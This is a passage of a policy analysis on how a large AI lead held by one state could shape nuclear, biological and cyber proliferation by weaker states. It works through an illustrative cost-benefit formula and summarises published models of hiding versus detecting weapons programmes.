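A government would still have to reveal a biological weapon to deter anyone with it, and AI could make revealing it even less useful. A dominant state with better AI could detect an outbreak earlier and design vaccines faster, so it would lose less from an attack and gain more from any warning. But it would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccines, and a fast-spreading disease could kill many people in the meantime. The disease could also reach the state that released it, which probably has weaker hospitals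 and less vaccine.

Researchers have shown that AI can help design chemical weapons. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues reported that a drug-discovery program, set to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, proposed 40,000 possibly lethal molecules in under six hours, though only as computer designs. Weak states already know how to make nerve agents but struggle to deliver enough of them to unprotected people. A new agent might evade existing detectors or resist existing treatments, but it would not let a weak state reach a distant country.

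AI could do more for cyber deterrence. If it let a weak state find new flaws in its opponent's systems every month, the state could reveal one to prove that it had others, even though the opponent would then repair it. But the dominant state could use better models, and more copies of them, to search its own systems and repair the flaws first. The weak state's best chance may therefore be old equipment in power stations and hospitals, where the owners take months to fix even the flaws they know about. Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in general.

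## Whether an AI-dominant state would cause more or less proliferation

A weak state would have more to fear from a country with a long lead in AI, and so a stronger reason to want a bomb. But the same lead could make a bomb harder to finish and less reliable once built. Which effect is larger may change as the lead grows.

A simple formula, which is an illustration and not a published model, puts these effects together. For a weak state at odds with the dominant one, let

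- *v* be the loss that a working deterrent would avert;
- *q* be the chance that the state completes one;
- *d* be its reliability once built;
- *c* be the cost of the programme;
- *r* be the added risk of attack that the programme brings;
- *l* be the loss if that attack comes.

The state gains by starting a programme if

*v* × *q* × *d* − *c* − *r* × *l* > 0.

What Debs and Monteiro call willingness depends here mainly on *v*, *d* and *c*, and what they call opportunity depends on *q* and *r*.

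| Term | Likely effect of a growing AI lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Rises, because the dominant state can do more harm and has less to restrain it | Monteiro argues this about dominance in general; applying it to AI is inference |
| *q* | Could rise or fall, because AI could help both to hide a programme and to find one | Published arguments on both sides |
| *d* | Falls, if AI helps an attacker to find or disable weapons | Published forecasts, mostly about Russia and China |
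| *r* | Rises, if attacking becomes cheaper for the dominant state | Inference |

The next table works through three illustrative cases, with *c* at 5 and *l* at 20 throughout.

| Case | *v* | *q* | *d* | *r* | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | +7 |
| Threat visible, tools immature | 80 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | +25 |
| Mature dominance | 80 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −5 |

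In the middle case, weak governments can see the AI lead growing and expect to lose twice as much in a confrontation. But the dominant state is not yet any better at finding hidden plants or disarming small arsenals, so these governments have a much stronger motive to proliferate and face the same obstacles. If events follow this order, the danger of proliferation peaks during the transition and then falls.

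The peak appears only if governments become frightened before the dominant state's tools improve. That order seems plausible, because a government can read forecasts and watch data centres go up years before anyone builds the satellites and interceptors for a disarming strike. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. If weak governments do the same, they may become frightened too late to build nuclear weapons.

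### Whether AI would help more to hide a programme or to find one

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe a race between technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret and technologies that help others detect it. Language models might replace some of the experienced specialists that a weapons programme needs. Computer simulation can replace some tests that outsiders might notice, and 3D printing may reduce the need for large factories and imported parts. AI can also help others detect a programme by sorting satellite images and picking suspicious purchases out of trade and shipping records.

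Allison and Herzog expect methods of hiding a nuclear weapons programme to improve faster than methods of detecting one. Companies make general-purpose AI better at science and engineering because customers pay for it, whether or not it also helps a weapons programme. Detection tends to improve in bursts after a crisis, as it did after inspectors discovered the extent of Iraq's programme in 1991. Another scholar, Montgomery, argues that states struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is so widely used that most states will already have people who know how to work with it.

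In their model, hiding scores 20 today and detection scores 50. A secret programme will probably fail while detection is ahead and probably succeed once hiding overtakes it. Hiding improves at one of three speeds, up to a ceiling of 120. Detection gains 9 points over ten years in the ordinary case and 32 if governments invest heavily. The model assumes an average of one attempt every 20 years, but in one variant attempts become up to four times as frequent once hiding is far ahead. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected weapons programme within ten years.

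| Time for hiding to double at first | Ordinary detection | Heavy investment in detection | Ordinary detection, with extra attempts | Heavy investment, with extra attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very fast, they think governments should focus more on restricting the technology or reducing the reasons to want a bomb. Their model, which they present as an aid to thinking rather than a forecast, leaves out most political causes of proliferation.

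The bottom row follows largely from the assumptions. The model lets hiding reach 120 but detection only 82, even with heavy investment, so fast growth must eventually put hiding ahead. This happens after about 13 months in the ordinary case and about 17 months with heavy investment. The model also tests each attempt for detection only once, although a real programme has to stay hidden for years. If outsiders had a 10 percent chance of discovering a programme each year, it would have only a 35 percent chance of staying secret for ten years.

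The model also has no AI-dominant state, which is a more serious problem for this question. It assumes that proliferators have fast-improving commercial AI while detection improves in slow steps. A dominant state could run the best AI models on data from its own satellites and spies without waiting for an international agency to approve them, while a weak state might have only an older model that anyone can download. AI could therefore raise *q* if everyone has similar systems and lower it if one country is far ahead. This is an inference, but the result depends heavily on *q*. In the mature case above, returning *q* to 0.5 turns a loss of 5 into a gain of 5.

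Expert advice from an AI model also does not supply uranium or plutonium. It would help most with turning that material into a weapon, the final stage, which can be done in small laboratories that are hard for outsiders to find. A state like Iran, which may still have a large stock of enriched uranium, would therefore gain more from this advice than a state that has to build an enrichment plant first.

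### Acting before the lead is complete

Published work on preventive action in AI races is mostly about the United States and China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, and think it especially plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* argues that neither country is likely to go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, but that a government might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban Missile Crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

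A weak state could have the same fear of future domination but no realistic way to stop the leader's project. Its nearest substitute for a preventive attack would be to get a nuclear weapon before the leader's lead was complete. None of these works makes that argument, but it follows from the same fear.

Such a rush makes the most sense for weak states with nuclear latency, meaning those that could build a bomb quickly. Suppose that small arsenals would become unreliable in ten years. A state that needs eight years to build a bomb would get two years of good protection from it, while a state that needs one year would get nine. The dominant state could see this too, and would have a reason to attack the latent states early.

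The threat of such an attack might not be enough to discourage them. In the middle case, even a certain attack (*r* = 1) would leave the weak state with a net gain of 11 if it could still finish the bomb as easily. If the attack would also wreck the programme, reducing *q* to 0.2, the gain would become a loss of about 11. These results assume that an attack would do the weak state only a quarter as much harm as a working deterrent would prevent, which would not be true of a war to overthrow its government.

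The transition could also last a long time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would let a country dominate the rest. In their example, a country at level 30 of AI capability might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals could stay close by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its projects. Weak states might then spend many years in the middle case, afraid of a leader whose tools never become good enough to make a bomb useless. A close rival might also protect a weak state's programme to keep the leader occupied, as the United States tolerated Pakistan's programme for its own reasons in the 1980s.

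### Opponents, small nuclear powers and uneasy allies

The three cases describe opponents that do not have the bomb. Monteiro offers some evidence that such states respond to a more visible threat. He attributes the new momentum of Iran's programme in the 1990s mainly to the larger American presence in the region after the 1991 war with Iraq. He also says that North Korea moved quickly to get a deterrent once the United States began trying to change the international order in late 2001. North Korea had started secretly buying enrichment technology before then, so his evidence is stronger that the threat affected when North Korea got the bomb than that it made North Korea want one.

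An opponent that gives up on nuclear weapons might turn to biological ones, which are cheaper and easier to hide. The formula suggests this would usually be a poor choice. A secret weapon deters nobody, so *d* is zero and the weapon only leaves the state worse off. If the state announces the weapon, *d* might still be only 0.1 because the effects are so unpredictable. With *v* at 80, *q* at 0.8 and *c* at 1, the state loses about 5 if the announcement raises *r* to 0.5. A desperate government could still judge these numbers differently, especially if it thought AI had made the weapon more reliable.

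Existing small nuclear powers, such as North Korea, have already built a bomb, so *q* is 1 and most of the cost is in the past. With 5 for upkeep and the other numbers from the mature case, North Korea would gain 25 by keeping its weapons (80 × 0.5 − 5 − 10). An unreliable arsenal can therefore be worth keeping even when it would not be worth building. Such a state would probably build more weapons to make up for each one being less reliable. AI dominance could then increase the number of nuclear weapons without adding new nuclear states.

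Uneasy allies of the dominant state, such as South Korea and Japan, could probably finish a bomb, and their protector is very unlikely to attack them, but they could lose its protection and trade. With *q* and *d* at 0.9, *c* at 10 and *r* at zero, an ally loses about 2 by building a bomb if *v* is 10 and gains about 6 if *v* is 20. Fairly small doubts about its protector could change its decision.

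An AI lead could ease or deepen those doubts. Better missile defences would make the American promise to defend Seoul more believable, because keeping it would put American cities in less danger. But a country with long-range autonomous weapons might need fewer foreign bases and so have less reason to keep its allies. Allison and Herzog estimate how often states attempt a secret programme partly from about ten technologically advanced treaty members that already understand the whole process of making nuclear material. That description fits Japan better than most weak opponents of the United States, so their results may apply more to allies than to the states in Monteiro's theory.

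### From unipolarity to hegemony

Monteiro's theory covers a unipole but not a hegemon in the strict sense, and he does not discuss AI or how a unipole might become a hegemon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* notes that a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace a world of independent states with a hierarchy.

Monteiro's categories still help show how the transition might unfold. If AI made the arsenals of today's major powers fail, those states would become minor powers one by one, probably starting with North Korea and ending with Russia or China. Weak states would also lose any hope they had of a great-power protector. On this reasoning, the motive Monteiro describes for acquiring nuclear weapons would be strongest shortly before his theory stopped applying.

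AI could also remove one of the limits that separate unipolarity from hegemony. In Monteiro's account, a unipole tied down by one war may give other recalcitrant states time to arm. A unipole with automated analysis and weapons might be able to watch and fight in many places at once. A complete hegemon could stop any programme it found, so *q* would be close to zero and weak states would rarely try to build a bomb, however much they wanted one.

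Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. A state could also gain such a lead and decide not to use it, in which case it would not be a hegemon in Monteiro's sense, which requires actual control. Few weak states would prefer a leader that used its full power, but the risk of proliferation could be higher under one that held back. Other governments would still be free to start nuclear programmes and would have good reason to fear that the leader might change its mind.

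### Restraint and shared benefits

A dominant state could try to weaken the motive for proliferation by limiting what it threatens or by sharing what it gains from AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies sharing between two countries racing to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. Suppose the winner gains 100 and the loser nothing, while a hasty launch exposes both to an expected loss of 150. The winner ends up with −50 and the loser with −150. If each expects the other to launch, each does better by launching first, although both would be better off if neither launched. A worse disaster wouldn't remove the incentive to go first, because it would harm both equally. But if the winner had to give the loser half the prize, both would end up with −100 and neither would gain by going first.

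A weak state is not in this race and cannot win it, so applying Tan's argument to nuclear proliferation is an inference. Shared benefits would add to *c*, because the state could lose them by building a bomb. In the middle case, they would have to be worth more than 25 to remove the gain from a bomb. If credible restraint also halved *v* to 40, benefits worth more than 7 would be enough.

How the dominant state shares the benefits of AI also matters. If it keeps its models on its own computers and lets other states use them, it can cut off any state that starts a nuclear programme. This gives those states a reason to comply, but it also increases the dependence they fear. If it gives the models away, it cannot take them back, and a state might use them to help hide a nuclear programme.

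A much stronger state's promise of restraint is hard to believe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* mentions that advanced AI could let countries make binding commitments. A government might, for example, program its weapons never to attack a country that has disarmed. But the weak state would have to check the program and trust that nobody could change it later, which would be very difficult if the other side were far better at AI. Promises would probably be more credible if they were made while several great powers could still enforce them.

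The dominant state's restraint would still matter even after AI had made small arsenals unreliable. A government that expects to be attacked whatever it does sees no added risk in building a bomb, so its *r* is zero. In the mature case, setting *r* to zero is enough to change the result from −5 to +5.
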